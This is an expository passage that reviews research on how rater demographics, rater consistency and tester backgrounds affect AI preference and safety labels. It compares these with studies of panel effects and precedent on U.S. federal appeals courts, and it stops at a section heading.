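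Researchers disagree about whether demographics help predict an individual's labels, which is a more demanding test. In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues added one demographic attribute at a time to a model that predicted raters' toxicity labels. It did no better than a model without this information or one that grouped raters at random. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue that this approach was too coarse. They combined many attributes, including education, political ideology, age, gender, race and sexuality, and found a substantial improvement.

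They measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On hate speech, their demographic model scored 0.725, compared with 0.415 for a model that used only the text. But the two models also learned from different labels, majority labels for the text-only model and individual ones for the demographic model. The gain also depended heavily on the software that converted the text into numbers. With two common alternatives, BERT and RoBERTa, the text-only model scored about 0.70 and the demographic model only about 0.01 more. On toxicity, the gain with these alternatives was a little over 0.03.

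Their design also makes it hard to tell group views from personal habits. Zhang and Çöltekin tested their model on new texts, but nearly all the raters in the hate speech test had also supplied labels for training. A profile that combines this many attributes may fit only a handful of people in the pool, so the model could have learned how those particular people label. The test therefore doesn't show how well a profile predicts a newcomer's labels, which is what matters when raters turn over.

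Occhipinti and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that found that raters' earlier labels, or the values they express, predict their judgments better than demographics do.

Quotas are therefore a poor way to preserve a mix of views. At the odds ratio for toxicity, if half of women call an answer toxic, 45% of men do. Raising women's share of the pool from 30% to 70% then raises the proportion of raters who call it toxic from 46.5% to 48.5%. Two groups of women from different recruiting agencies could easily differ by more than two points. A company that wants to preserve the mix has to measure raters' views directly, for example by giving all raters some of the same disputed items. Zhang and Çöltekin recommend a shared set of this kind for studying minority opinions, because under random assignment non-binary raters supplied only 64 of the 10,359 labels in their hate speech test.

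Quotas still prevent a company from leaving a group out entirely. That matters if raters are supposed to represent the public, and also because a group may know things that others don't about what insults or endangers its members.

Companies cannot safely fill the gaps by asking a language model to answer as a member of a missing group. When Occhipinti and colleagues tried this, the instruction moved the models' answers closer to the real judgments of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, whom a quota would be most likely to protect. The effect was strongest for judgments of offensiveness.

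Even a pool with the right mix of views may produce a one-sided model. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked 25 language models for a single recommendation on each of their dilemmas, repeating each dilemma 20 times. When human raters were evenly split, a typical model gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time, so its users would see almost no sign that people disagreed.

### How stable is one rater?

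Replacing a rater matters less if the original rater would have changed their mind anyway. To test whether people do change their minds, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including expected years of life gained, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that participants would not recognize the repeats.

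The researchers analyzed 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks and passed all attention checks. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favored the same patient. If each answer is independent of the last, a person who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give two different answers to the same question about a third of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Some disagreement between ratings collected in March and in September would therefore appear even if the same person gave both.

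In a large pool, many of these changes would cancel out, because some people would switch from patient A to patient B and others would do the reverse. A lasting change in how people decide is more serious. To look for one, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session and measured how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choice, beyond what chance would produce. This overlap fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12, so a gap of a few days explained very little of the variation.

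Participants differed greatly from one another, which the average doesn't show. Of the 404 participants, 147 were relatively stable both in their repeated answers and in the models fitted to their choices, while 153 were relatively unstable in both. The stable participants came to rely more heavily on the features they considered most important. The unstable ones kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave to each. One type of AI model, trained separately on each person's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable participants than for the stable ones. In three of four tests, its errors on the unstable participants also increased with time since training.

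The choices alone don't reveal why someone changed. A participant who considers fewer features by the fifth session may have worked out what really matters, or may just be tired. A developer might want to follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, and Keswani and colleagues argue that telling them apart requires asking people for their reasons. (Whether a considered change of view should count is a separate question from whether it occurred.)

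The participants were laypeople making imaginary decisions. Professional raters, who judge hundreds of similar items, might become more consistent with practice or more careless with boredom. Only a third of the participants who passed the attention checks completed enough sessions for the analysis, and people who keep returning to a study may be more conscientious than average. Two weeks is also too short to show how much a person's views change over a year.

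### Ratings without opinions

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether some ratings express a preference at all. They studied two datasets, PRISM, in which people score chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where the same person scored identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

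The researchers classified 25 of the 44 ratings that changed substantially as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real opinion but respond because the task requires it. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. For example, one rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater was thinking about. Because the 44 include only ratings that changed substantially, these proportions do not mean that more than half of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgment of which content could plausibly prompt an opinion.

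When two PluriHarms prompts asked for the same thing in different words, a rater's two harm scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, one person gave the maximum score to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and zero to a request for the same kind of sabotage in more technical language.

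The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. A larger pool would reduce the effect of errors made equally in both directions, but it wouldn't correct a tendency to score lower. This helps explain the earlier finding that removing inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts. Removing any group of raters would reverse some close votes, but removing these raters also made the pool stricter.

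Quality control therefore also changes who is in the rater pool. A vendor that dismisses inconsistent raters may unintentionally make the next model more cautious. This may be an improvement if the permissive scores came from people who weren't paying attention, but Ghafouri and colleagues caution that the effect of such filtering on reward models is still an open question. A vendor would have to find inconsistent raters by testing them with repeated or reworded items, because demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the variation in consistency.

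*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the further possibility, still untested, that raters' distress affects their judgments. If it does, the effect could be hard to average away, because a sudden pay cut or a week of disturbing material might affect many raters at once. Their verdicts could then shift together even if the pool's membership and demographics stayed the same.

### Who writes the test prompts

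None of these experiments varied the people who supplied the cases. Ali and colleagues took their prompts from existing collections, including one from red-teaming, and kept those with words related to gender. Using the same cases for everyone let them isolate the effect of the raters, but their results don't show what a different red team would have found.

Testers' backgrounds plausibly matter. Zhang and Çöltekin note that members of a group may be especially sensitive to text that attacks that group, and that raters who receive items at random may see too little of such text for this sensitivity to show. A red-teamer from the group could write such text deliberately. Expertise might matter too. A tester who has never heard of boron controls is unlikely to ask a chatbot how to override them, and the reactor example shows that technical wording can change a rater's verdict from one end of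 the scale to the other. Neither point shows how large the effect is.

A developer could measure how testers' backgrounds affect what they find by giving two red teams with different backgrounds the same model and the same number of hours. A single set of raters would then judge all the outputs without knowing which team had found them. The developer could compare the number of harmful outputs and the kinds of harm. Without a comparison like this, if harmful outputs fall after a change of testers, the developer can't tell whether the model has become safer or the company has lost the person who knew how to elicit them.

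## How much does a court's decision depend on which judges sit?

For decades, the federal courts of appeals have unintentionally provided a comparison of this kind, which researchers call a natural experiment. Each court assigns judges to panels more or less at random, so panels with different members hear similar cases on average. If panels of Democratic appointees side with workers who allege discrimination more often than panels of Republican appointees do, the difference is probably due to the judges rather than the strength of the claims.

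Most of these studies classify judges by the party of the president who appointed them. The measure is rough, since presidents sometimes pick judges who do not share their views, but it is objective and available for every judge.

### A judge's party and the colleagues' party

*Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004) tested three hypotheses about politically contested cases. The first was that a judge's party predicts the judge's vote. The other two were that this tendency weakens when both colleagues on the panel come from the other party and strengthens when both come from the judge's own party. These last two hypotheses describe panel effects, the influence of colleagues on a judge's own vote.

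They collected 4,958 published decisions, containing 14,874 votes, on subjects such as affirmative action, sex discrimination, disability, pollution rules, abortion and the death penalty. They coded each vote as liberal or conservative. For example, a vote to give a sex discrimination plaintiff any relief counted as liberal. Overall, Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51% of the time and Republican appointees 38%. The table leaves out three subjects on which the two groups barely differed.

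| The judge's two colleagues | Liberal votes by Republican appointees | Liberal votes by Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|
| Two Republican appointees | 30% | 45% |
| One from each party | 35% | 51% |
| Two Democratic appointees | 44% | 63% |

A judge's colleagues mattered about as much as the judge's party. Changing the party of both colleagues shifted Republican appointees' votes by 14 points and Democratic appointees' votes by 18, while the gap between the parties in any one row is 15 to 19 points. A Republican appointee with two Democratic colleagues voted almost exactly like a Democratic appointee with two Republican ones. In affirmative action cases, the lone Republican was slightly more likely than the lone Democrat to uphold the programme (65% against 61%).

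Case outcomes followed the same pattern. All-Republican panels reached a liberal result 34% of the time, panels with one Democratic appointee 39%, panels with two 50%, and all-Democratic panels 61%. If the panels heard similar mixes of cases, at least 27 of every 100 cases would have come out differently before an all-Democratic panel than before an all-Republican one.

Part of that gap would exist even if judges ignored one another, because majority voting exaggerates differences between judges, as it does between raters. If every judge voted independently at their party's average rate, the gap between the two kinds of one-party panel would be about 19 points. The part due to majority voting is probably smaller than that, because all three judges hear the same arguments and a strong case tends to persuade them all. The judges' influence on one another plausibly accounts for much of the rest.

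Sunstein and colleagues found no meaningful difference between judges of the two parties on three subjects: criminal appeals, claims that the government had taken private property without compensation, and challenges to Congress's power to regulate commerce. There was therefore no party difference for a judge's colleagues to strengthen or weaken. The result for criminal appeals is more surprising because the cases came from three courts with a reputation for ideological division. In the commerce cases, judges of both parties upheld the law at least 95% of the time.

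Abortion and death penalty cases showed a third pattern, in which judges' votes depended on the party that appointed them but not on who else sat on the panel. In abortion cases, Republican appointees cast pro-choice votes about half the time and Democratic appointees about 70% of the time. All-Republican panels reached a pro-choice result in 53% of these cases and all-Democratic panels in 78%. A panel's composition can therefore change its decision even when the judges don't influence one another.

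The pattern was not clear in every subject. The campaign finance sample had only 55 cases, too few to establish either effect. In race discrimination cases, Republican appointees were more favorable to plaintiffs on all-Republican panels than on mixed ones, a result the researchers could not explain.

In *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010) examined 13 areas of law and found consistent effects of a judge's sex in only one, sex discrimination. They found that it made no difference in sexual harassment cases.

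### From controversial cases to the whole docket

Sunstein and colleagues chose subjects likely to divide judges. Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, both former chief judges of the D.C. Circuit, argued that a judge's politics is irrelevant to most of the courts of appeals' work. Cohen (2024), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, tested this view on about 650,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020, including routine cases and those without a published opinion.

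Cohen found that the political parties of a panel's judges help predict the outcome in categories that make up more than 90% of cases. In six categories where one side seems weaker than the other, each additional Democratic appointee raised the odds that the weaker side would win. In civil cases between apparent equals, panels with more Democratic appointees were less likely to defer to the trial court.

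The 90% figure means that nine in ten cases belong to a category where panel composition makes a detectable difference on average. A dataset this large can detect very small differences, so the figure does not mean that a different panel would have changed the result in nine cases out of ten. Edwards and Wald could be wrong that politics has no influence on routine cases and still be right that the law settles most of them.

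*Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2024) gives a better idea of the size of the effect by measuring how often panels reversed trial judges in more than 400,000 cases. In published cases after 2000, all-Republican panels reversed Republican-appointed trial judges about 39% of the time, and all-Democratic panels reversed them about 48% of the time. This nine-point gap is much smaller than the 27-point gap in the contested subjects, but the two figures measure different things. A reversal can be liberal in one case and conservative in the next, so some ideological differences may cancel out in the reversal rate.

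Cohen and Dehejia's method also addresses a weakness of the earlier research. A panel decides both who wins and whether to publish its opinion. If some panels publish more readily than others, the published cases may not be comparable across panels, even though random assignment makes the full set of cases comparable. Cohen and Dehejia modeled the two decisions together and found that party still had an influence in both published and unpublished cases.

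Their main question was whether panels favor trial judges of their own party. Since 2000 they have, but only slightly. All-Democratic panels reversed Republican-appointed trial judges 1.6 percentage points more often than Democratic-appointed ones, and all-Republican panels favored Republican appointees by 1.3 points. The pattern was strongest in ideological disputes, which suggests that it has more to do with shared legal philosophy than with party loyalty.

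Before 2000 they found no significant favoritism of this kind. It then appeared even among judges appointed earlier, so new appointments cannot fully explain it. Similarly, an organization could be wrong to blame every shift in its judgments on newcomers.

### How party came to matter, and how mixed panels moderate it

The influence of party is fairly recent. Kastellec (2011), in *Panel Composition and Voting on the U.S. Courts of Appeals over Time*, analyzed a random sample of published decisions from 1961 to 2002. Until the second half of the 1980s, all-Republican and all-Democratic panels did not consistently differ. From 1981 to 1985, both reached liberal results in roughly 45% of cases. By 2000–2002, the rate was 52% for all-Democratic panels and 29% for all-Republican panels. Kastellec suggests that the gap grew because presidents had begun to pay more attention to ideology when choosing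 judges and Congress had become more polarized.

Balancing a court's panels by party would have done little to balance their votes in 1970, when a judge's party predicted little about how the judge voted, but by 2000 party predicted a good deal. An organization that measures the views in its rater pool therefore has to repeat the measurement from time to time.

Kastellec also counted how often each kind of panel occurs. Near the end of Harry Truman's presidency, after twenty years of Democratic presidents, fewer than half of panels included appointees of both parties. From 1945 to 1953 every judge on the Ninth Circuit was a Democratic appointee. Since the mid-1950s the presidency has switched parties more often, and around 70% to 80% of panels have been mixed.

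The choice of judges matters less when panels include both parties. In *Hierarchical and Collegial Politics on the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2011), Kastellec imagines courts where two judges of one party decide exactly as three would. In the contested cases studied by Sunstein and colleagues, panels on such courts would reach a liberal result 34% of the time with a Republican majority and 61% with a Democratic one. The actual rates for mixed panels were 39% and 50%. For most litigants, the majority's party therefore changed the chance of a liberal result by about 11 percentage points rather than 27.

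Some scholars have proposed requiring a judge from each party on every panel. Kastellec doubts this would achieve much, since most panels already meet the requirement. A mixed panel also narrows the range of outcomes, but if one party's appointees read a statute correctly and the other's do not, it pulls some decisions away from the right answer.

### Why would two judges give way to one?

Judges vote differently depending on who else is on the panel, which is puzzling because two judges can outvote the third. The clearest example is the sex discrimination cases that Kim (2009) analyzed in *Deliberation and Strategy on the United States Courts of Appeals*. Democratic appointees voted for the plaintiff 79% of the time on all-Democratic panels but 52% of the time when two of them sat with one Republican appointee. Only 48 panels were all-Democratic, so the 79% figure could be off by about ten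 points, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

One explanation of panel effects is that judges are reluctant to dissent. Writing a dissenting opinion takes time, can strain relations with colleagues and does not change the result. Only about 10% of appellate decisions contain one. This explains why an outnumbered judge might go along with the others, but it doesn't readily explain why the majority would compromise, since two judges who expect the third to give in have no need to. A partial explanation is that a dissent also makes work for the majority, who may have to reply to it.

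Deliberation could change how all three judges vote. A colleague with a different outlook may point out a fact or precedent the others missed, and Edwards describes appellate judging as this kind of exchange. Group psychology could also produce similar votes without anyone learning anything. People tend to conform when they are alone in their opinion, and like-minded people who talk together tend to become more extreme.

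Two other explanations depend on courts above the panel. The legal scholars Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller propose that the lone judge acts as a whistleblower. If the majority strays from established law, the lone judge can threaten to expose this in a dissent and attract a higher court's attention. Edwards called the idea "absurd", and Wald wrote that threats of dissent seldom change a panel's course. The second explanation is that, even without a threat, the majority might moderate its decision to avoid a rehearing by the full court.

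Kim devised a way to tell these accounts apart. If panel effects come only from discussion among the three judges, the views of higher courts should make no difference. If judges are wary of being overruled, a lone judge should have more influence when a higher court shares that judge's outlook. Kim found no sign that the Supreme Court's leanings mattered, but the full court's leanings did. When the lone judge was closer to the full court than the majority was, the majority was less likely to vote along party lines and the lone judge was more likely to do so.

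This counts against explanations based only on what happens within the panel, but it does not establish the whistleblower theory. In a later reply, *Exploring Panel Effects*, Kim says the study was not designed to test that theory. The full court rehears fewer than 1% of cases, so the threat of review is weak. A lone judge whose views match the full court's may simply have more of that court's precedents to cite.

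Kastellec ran a related test on 2,100 cases from 1986 to 2005, when the Supreme Court was conservative. The table gives estimates of how often judges in the panel's majority cast liberal votes, with and without a judge of the other party on the panel.

| Party of the panel's majority | Party that controlled the full court | No opposing judge | One opposing judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Republican | 27% | 34% |
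| Republican | Democratic | 35% | 35% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 62% | 52% |
| Democratic | Republican | 67% | 48% |

In the first row, a lone Democratic appointee moved the majority by seven points despite having no ally in either higher court. This is good evidence that something inside the panel matters, whether persuasion, social pressure or the wish to avoid a dissent. The last row is evidence that higher courts matter too, since Democratic majorities moved most, by 19 points, when both the full court and the Supreme Court leaned the other way.

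In the second row, a lone Democratic appointee backed by a Democratic full court should have had more influence than one without that support, but the estimated difference is zero. Kastellec takes this as a sign that a conservative Supreme Court limited what the full court could do. But the estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with the effect in the first row, so the zero may be noise. The extra influence of a Republican full court on Democratic majorities was also no longer statistically significant in one of Kastellec's alternative models, although its size was unchanged. Because the Supreme Court stayed conservative throughout the period, the data are not enough to tell whether Democratic appointees yielded more because of the Court or for some other reason.

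The tests support a mixture of causes. The burden of dissenting is not a sufficient explanation, discussion within the panel probably has some effect, and the full court's views seem to add to it. The role of the Supreme Court remains disputed. *Strategic Anticipation and En Banc Oversight Procedures* compares courts with and without an easier form of full-court review, like the Seventh Circuit's practice of circulating drafts instead of rehearing the case. Ideology had substantially less influence on panels in courts with the easier procedure. Those courts may differ in other ways, but the finding fits the idea that judges moderate their decisions when colleagues can easily check them.

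### Is the assignment really random?

All of this research depends on the assumption that courts don't steer certain cases to certain judges. Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, tested part of this assumption. They gathered records of more than 10,000 panels that sat in 12 courts between 2008 and 2013. They then simulated those five years 100,000 times, drawing panels at random from the same judges, and compared the number of Republican appointees on the real and simulated panels.

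In four of the 12 courts, the real panels differed from the simulated random ones by more than chance would usually produce. The Ninth Circuit was the clearest case, with 505 panels that had no Republican appointee, compared with 442 in the simulation. If panels were assigned at random, each court would have a 10% chance of failing this test, and four or more of the 12 would fail less than 3% of the time.

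The result depends on what counts as a panel. Some courts draw three judges once and have them sit together for several days. When Chilton and Levy counted such a run as a single panel, only two courts failed, which would happen by chance about a third of the time. They prefer their first definition because the decision to keep three judges together for longer could itself be nonrandom.

They found no reason to suspect manipulation. Courts schedule around holidays, spread out each judge's sittings and respect the preferences of semi-retired judges who volunteer their time. If two judges of the same party like to sit in the same week, the court will end up with too many one-party panels without anyone planning it.

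Chilton and Levy tested which judges sit together, not which cases they receive. This kind of imbalance, such as an excess of all-Democratic panels, biases a comparison with other panels only if those panels also get unusual cases. Cohen and Dehejia checked for this in their own data and found that cases and panels appeared to be matched at random. The imbalance is a reason to run such checks, particularly in studies of a single court, but it is unlikely to explain differences that appear across many courts and subjects.

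### Raters who work alone and panels that confer

Three raters who label an answer separately are like the judges in the abortion cases. Their votes can differ because of who they are, but no rater influences another. If a company replaces one of them, only one of the three labels is affected.

On a review panel that discusses its cases, a replacement can also change the votes of the people who stay. In the contested court cases, Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51% of the time when they sat with one colleague from each party, and 63% of the time when both colleagues were Democratic appointees. Suppose someone who favors detailed medical answers replaces the one cautious member of a three-person panel. The other two may now approve a painkiller answer they would have sent back a month earlier, although neither has changed their mind about painkillers. Turnover in a small standing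 panel can therefore cause more drift than the number of departures suggests.

The size of the effect in courts can't be used to predict its size among raters, because presidents choose judges partly for their views, while companies mostly choose raters for skill or availability. The demographic gaps among raters are also smaller than the party gaps among judges.

The explanations for judges' behavior may apply to raters better than the numbers do. A review platform that lets members approve a colleague's verdict with one click but requires a written reason for disagreeing makes dissent more work than agreement, as it is for judges. A panel that expects a senior policy team to check its work may start to anticipate that team's views, as judges seem to anticipate the full court's. A rater who works alone can also do this if a supervisor grades the labels, and raters who label separately but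 share a chat room may still influence each other.

Panel effects also make a review panel's agreement harder to interpret, because some members may have stopped objecting. If members record private verdicts before they talk, the company can compare those verdicts with the final vote to see how often discussion changed the result, and in whose favor.

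## Do rotating court panels follow earlier panels?

Precedent should limit how much the choice of judges matters, since a panel must follow earlier panels' published decisions even if it would have decided differently. In the Sixth Circuit, which hears appeals from Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, panels almost never overrule one another openly. But judges who dislike a precedent can avoid it in other ways, so it is hard to measure how often they comply.

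The most common way for a panel to avoid an earlier panel's precedent is to distinguish it, by pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies a different result. A panel can also rely on another precedent that points the opposite way, or conclude that a later decision by the Supreme Court or the full court has undermined the earlier one. Any of these moves can be proper. *Horizontal Stare Decisis on the U.S. Court of Appeals* (Lee, 2004) gives the example of a Sixth Circuit panel that set a stricter standard in 1995 for the complaints of some civil rights plaintiffs. Another panel dropped that standard in 2002, citing a 1998 Supreme Court decision.

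### Two measures of compliance

Lee traced the precedents that Sixth Circuit panels set in 1995 and 1996 on criminal procedure, sentencing and civil rights. The study covered 499 later citations in which a panel either discussed one of these precedents at some length or treated it negatively. Keycite, a commercial service that tracks how courts use earlier cases, classed 81.2% of the citations as positive. In 73 of the 94 negative ones, the panel distinguished the precedent. In the other 21, the panel treated the precedent more harshly, for example by casting doubt on it, and in at least five of those the panel was responding to a change in the law that the panel itself had not made.

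Lee (2005) then applied a different measure to the same 499 citations in *Precedent Direction and Compliance*. A decision counted as liberal if it gave a criminal defendant any relief or favored a civil rights plaintiff, and as conservative otherwise. A panel complied if its decision went in the same direction as the precedent it cited. On this measure, compliance was only 60.7% overall, 54.2% in published cases and 67.9% in unpublished ones.

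The painkiller example helps explain the gap between 81.2% and 60.7%. Suppose a March panel approves an answer that gives the usual dose. In September, another panel reviews the same advice to a user who has been drinking, and requires a referral to a pharmacist. If the September panel writes that it is applying the March decision, a citation service may record compliance, even if the alcohol was only a pretext. A comparison of outcomes will record noncompliance because the panels required different answers, however good a reason the alcohol was for the difference.

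Lee describes how the political scientists Scott McClurg and Scott Comparato tested both measures on a small sample. They read 39 state high court decisions that cited the same Supreme Court precedent, and judged that 17 did not comply with it. Keycite identified nine of the 17. Comparing outcomes identified 15, but also wrongly flagged seven decisions that complied weakly. Lee concludes that the true rate of noncompliance in the Sixth Circuit sample is probably between the two estimates, 18.8% and 39.3%.

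Neither measure covers precedents that a panel should have cited but ignored. Lee doubts that panels could often do this unchallenged, because about 71% of them included appointees of both parties, and a judge who disagreed with the majority could point out the omission.

Even the lower figure of 60.7% may overstate the influence of precedent. Most criminal appeals fail, and 72% of the later cases had a conservative outcome, so many would have matched a conservative precedent anyway. If the precedents had made no difference, about 55% of outcomes would still have matched. Comparing outcomes by type of precedent is more informative. Panels reached a liberal result 35% of the time when they cited a liberal precedent and 24% when they cited a conservative one. The table rearranges Lee's figures to show where this difference comes from.

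| Type of case | Majority of the panel | Liberal results when citing a liberal precedent | Liberal results when citing a conservative precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | Democratic appointees | 28% | 11% |
| Unpublished | Republican appointees | 30% | 7% |
| Published | Democratic appointees | 43% | 46% |
| Published | Republican appointees | 38% | 26% |

In unpublished cases, the direction of the precedent mattered a lot, and the panel's party hardly mattered. In published cases, panels with Democratic majorities reached liberal results about equally often whichever kind of precedent they cited. Panels with Republican majorities showed a 12-point gap, but it is based on only about a hundred citations, so chance could explain it.

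Lee's explanation is that unpublished cases are mostly easy ones, where the law points to a single result, while published cases leave judges more room for their own preferences. If so, precedent keeps panels consistent mainly where they would seldom have disagreed. But part of the contrast may come from how panels decide what to publish. The Sixth Circuit's rules favor publishing an opinion that changes an existing rule or applies it to a new kind of situation, so departures from precedent tend to be published. The comparison of 35% with 24% avoids this problem because it includes both published and unpublished cases.

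In addition, only published opinions bind later panels. Varsava (2024) found that opinions by women and by Black judges received fewer citations than others, but that this difference disappeared after accounting for publication. The choice of what to publish may therefore affect whose reasoning influences later panels.

A review panel at an AI company could produce the same discrepancy between citations and outcomes. If its members must name the earlier decision they are following, they may comply almost perfectly on record while their verdicts drift. The company would also need to compare the verdicts and, where they diverge, read the cases to see whether differences between them justify the different verdicts.

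### Do panels follow precedents they dislike?

A panel that agrees with a precedent would probably have reached the same result without it, so high compliance does not prove that precedent constrains panels. Harold Spaeth and Jeffrey Segal looked for constraint at the Supreme Court by tracking justices who had dissented from a major decision. In later cases on the same issue, as Lee recounts, these justices deferred to the decision only 11.9% of the time. Unlike the Supreme Court, however, a court of appeals panel is not free to overrule its court's earlier decisions. Judges on the courts of appeals also dissent too rarely for researchers to repeat the test. Researchers instead compare panels that probably agree with a precedent to panels that probably do not.

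Contrary to Lee's expectation, panels were hardly more likely to treat a precedent negatively when the earlier panel's majority came from the other party (18.9%) than when it came from the same party (18.7%). Their treatment depended more on whether the precedent was liberal or conservative. Panels with Republican majorities treated 31% of liberal precedents negatively, compared with 18% for panels with Democratic majorities. For conservative precedents, the rates were 10% and 20%. The earlier panel's party did not reliably indicate the direction of its precedent, since Republican majorities had set only 56% of the conservative precedents and Democratic majorities only 57% of the liberal ones.

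Much larger studies have found that the earlier judges' party does affect whether later panels follow their opinions. Benjamin, Kim and Quinn (2024), in *Partisan Panel Composition and Reliance on Earlier Opinions in the Circuit Courts*, examined how the courts of appeals treated earlier opinions in all cases from 1974 to 2017, using labels from Shepard's, another citation service. They compared all-Democratic-appointee panels, all-Republican-appointee panels, and panels with one judge from the other party. They found that the effects of party have grown over time, particularly in the cases most likely to divide judges ideologically.

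*Twenty-first Century Split* (Benjamin, Quinn and Kim, 2023), a companion article on individual judges, analyzed 670,784 majority opinions to test whether the judges who wrote them were more likely to follow opinions by judges of their own party. "Following" an opinion meant relying on it as controlling authority, not just citing it. The differences between the parties were small on average over the whole period, but they were very small in the early years and large in recent years.

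The gap is wider for opinions by Democratic appointees than for those by Republican appointees. Benjamin and colleagues think the most likely reason is that Republican appointees have moved to the right at an accelerating pace while Democratic appointees have moved steadily to the left, though they say they cannot prove it. They also found differences within each party. For example, Black and White judges of the same party differed in how often they followed opinions by Black judges of that party. They suggest that race and gender reflect differences in ideology that party alone does not capture.

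Judges can produce this partisan pattern without knowingly favoring their political allies. A judge choosing among several precedents on the same point may prefer the one with the most persuasive reasoning without noticing who wrote it. If judges of one party tend to find the same arguments persuasive, the pattern will appear anyway.

Replacement of judges does not explain the trend. Partisan differences grew similarly among judges appointed decades ago and more recent appointees. The researchers also considered whether less partisan judges might have retired earlier, but the recent differences remained among judges who had served through the same long period, according to their summary in The Volokh Conspiracy's *With (Judicial) Friends Like These…*. Keeping the same judges on the bench would therefore not have prevented the divergence.

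These results are compatible with Lee's, partly because the studies measured different things. Lee examined how panels treated precedents they chose to discuss, while Benjamin and colleagues examined which opinions judges followed. A judge can rely on a congenial precedent without criticizing the rival one, so there is no negative treatment to count. Lee also grouped panels by the party of their majority, and most of those panels included a judge from the other party, whose presence tends to moderate votes.

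The studies also cover different periods. Lee's citations come from the first several years after 1995. Benjamin and colleagues write that if they had published twenty years earlier, which is almost exactly when Lee was writing, they could have reported that ideology was not a significant factor in which opinions judges followed. Lee found nearly identical rates for same-party and opposite-party panels, but the sample was small enough that the true difference could be as large as about seven percentage points.

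### Does a longer line of precedents leave less freedom?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared judges to novelists who take turns writing the chapters of a single book. The first author can do almost anything, but each later author has to continue the existing story. On this view, judges should have less freedom as precedents accumulate. The literary scholar Stanley Fish objected that every author is equally constrained, because later authors can always reinterpret the earlier chapters.

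Lindquist and Cross (2005), in *Empirically Testing Dworkin's Chain Novel Theory*, derived a prediction from the disagreement. If Dworkin was right, a judge's ideology should matter most when no precedent exists and less with each new decision.

The researchers began with cases of "first impression", in which a court faces a question that no precedent governs. They compared these with ordinary cases from the same four courts between 1984 and 1988, a total of 2,097 votes. They used lawyers' descriptions of the judges to place each judge on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative. Moving from the liberal end to the conservative end multiplied the odds of a conservative vote by about 1.6 in ordinary cases and about 3 in cases of first impression. If the most liberal judges cast conservative votes half the time, the most conservative would do so about 62% of the time in ordinary cases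 and 75% in cases of first impression.

The contrast was sharper in civil rights and civil liberties cases, where ideology had a strong effect on new questions but no statistically significant effect when precedent existed. In criminal cases, the difference was not significant.

These results suggest that having some precedent constrains judges more than having none. Judges could also produce this pattern by calling a case one of first impression to give themselves more room, but Lindquist and Cross consider this unlikely because dissenting judges rarely disputed the label. It is harder to rule out that new questions are more difficult. Ideology might then have more influence because the arguments are evenly balanced rather than because precedent is missing.

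In their second test, Lindquist and Cross followed one legal question for thirty years. A federal law from 1871 allows people to sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting "under color of" state law. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that the phrase can cover acts that the state forbids, and the number of lawsuits rose sharply. Courts then had to decide whether it covered defendants such as private schools, health care providers and off-duty police officers. Lindquist and Cross analyzed 939 votes in 350 of these cases, divided into three periods.

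The estimated effect of ideology was similar in 1961–1975 and 1976–1982, and larger in 1983–1990. The evidence for an increase is weak, since chance alone would produce a change of this size about 9% of the time. But the estimates are precise enough to count against the large decrease over successive periods that the chain novel theory predicts. Some lines of precedent also failed to hold. Early decisions strongly favored attorneys and creditors sued under the law, but plaintiffs later did much better against both.

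Lindquist and Cross suggest that a few clear precedents constrain judges, but that a large number gives them more freedom because they have more to choose from. They quote Patricia Wald's remark that there is "precedent nowadays for virtually every proposition". If this is right, a review panel could have more freedom with an archive of thousands of past rulings than with a short list of leading cases.

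Other explanations are possible. People stop bringing cases they are sure to lose, so the cases that reach the courts may become more doubtful over time. The researchers adjusted for five common types of case and found much the same pattern, but the cases within each type could still have become more doubtful. They also acknowledge that judges appointed in the later years may have been further apart ideologically. This is plausible because Kastellec found that the parties' appointees began to diverge in the second half of the 1980s. Precedent might have constrained each judge as much as before while the judges' preferences moved apart.

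Lee's first study contains evidence for both sides. Each time a published opinion discussed a precedent favorably, the odds that the next panel would also treat it positively rose by about 23%. This fits the idea that agreement makes further agreement more likely, although some precedents may collect favorable citations just because they are uncontroversial. But the odds of positive treatment also fell by about 1.6% with each month of a precedent's age, or roughly 44% over three years. Lee used age as a rough proxy for turnover in the court's membership. Statutes also change and unfamiliar facts arise as a precedent ages, so turnover may account for only part of the decline.

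### What the full court adds

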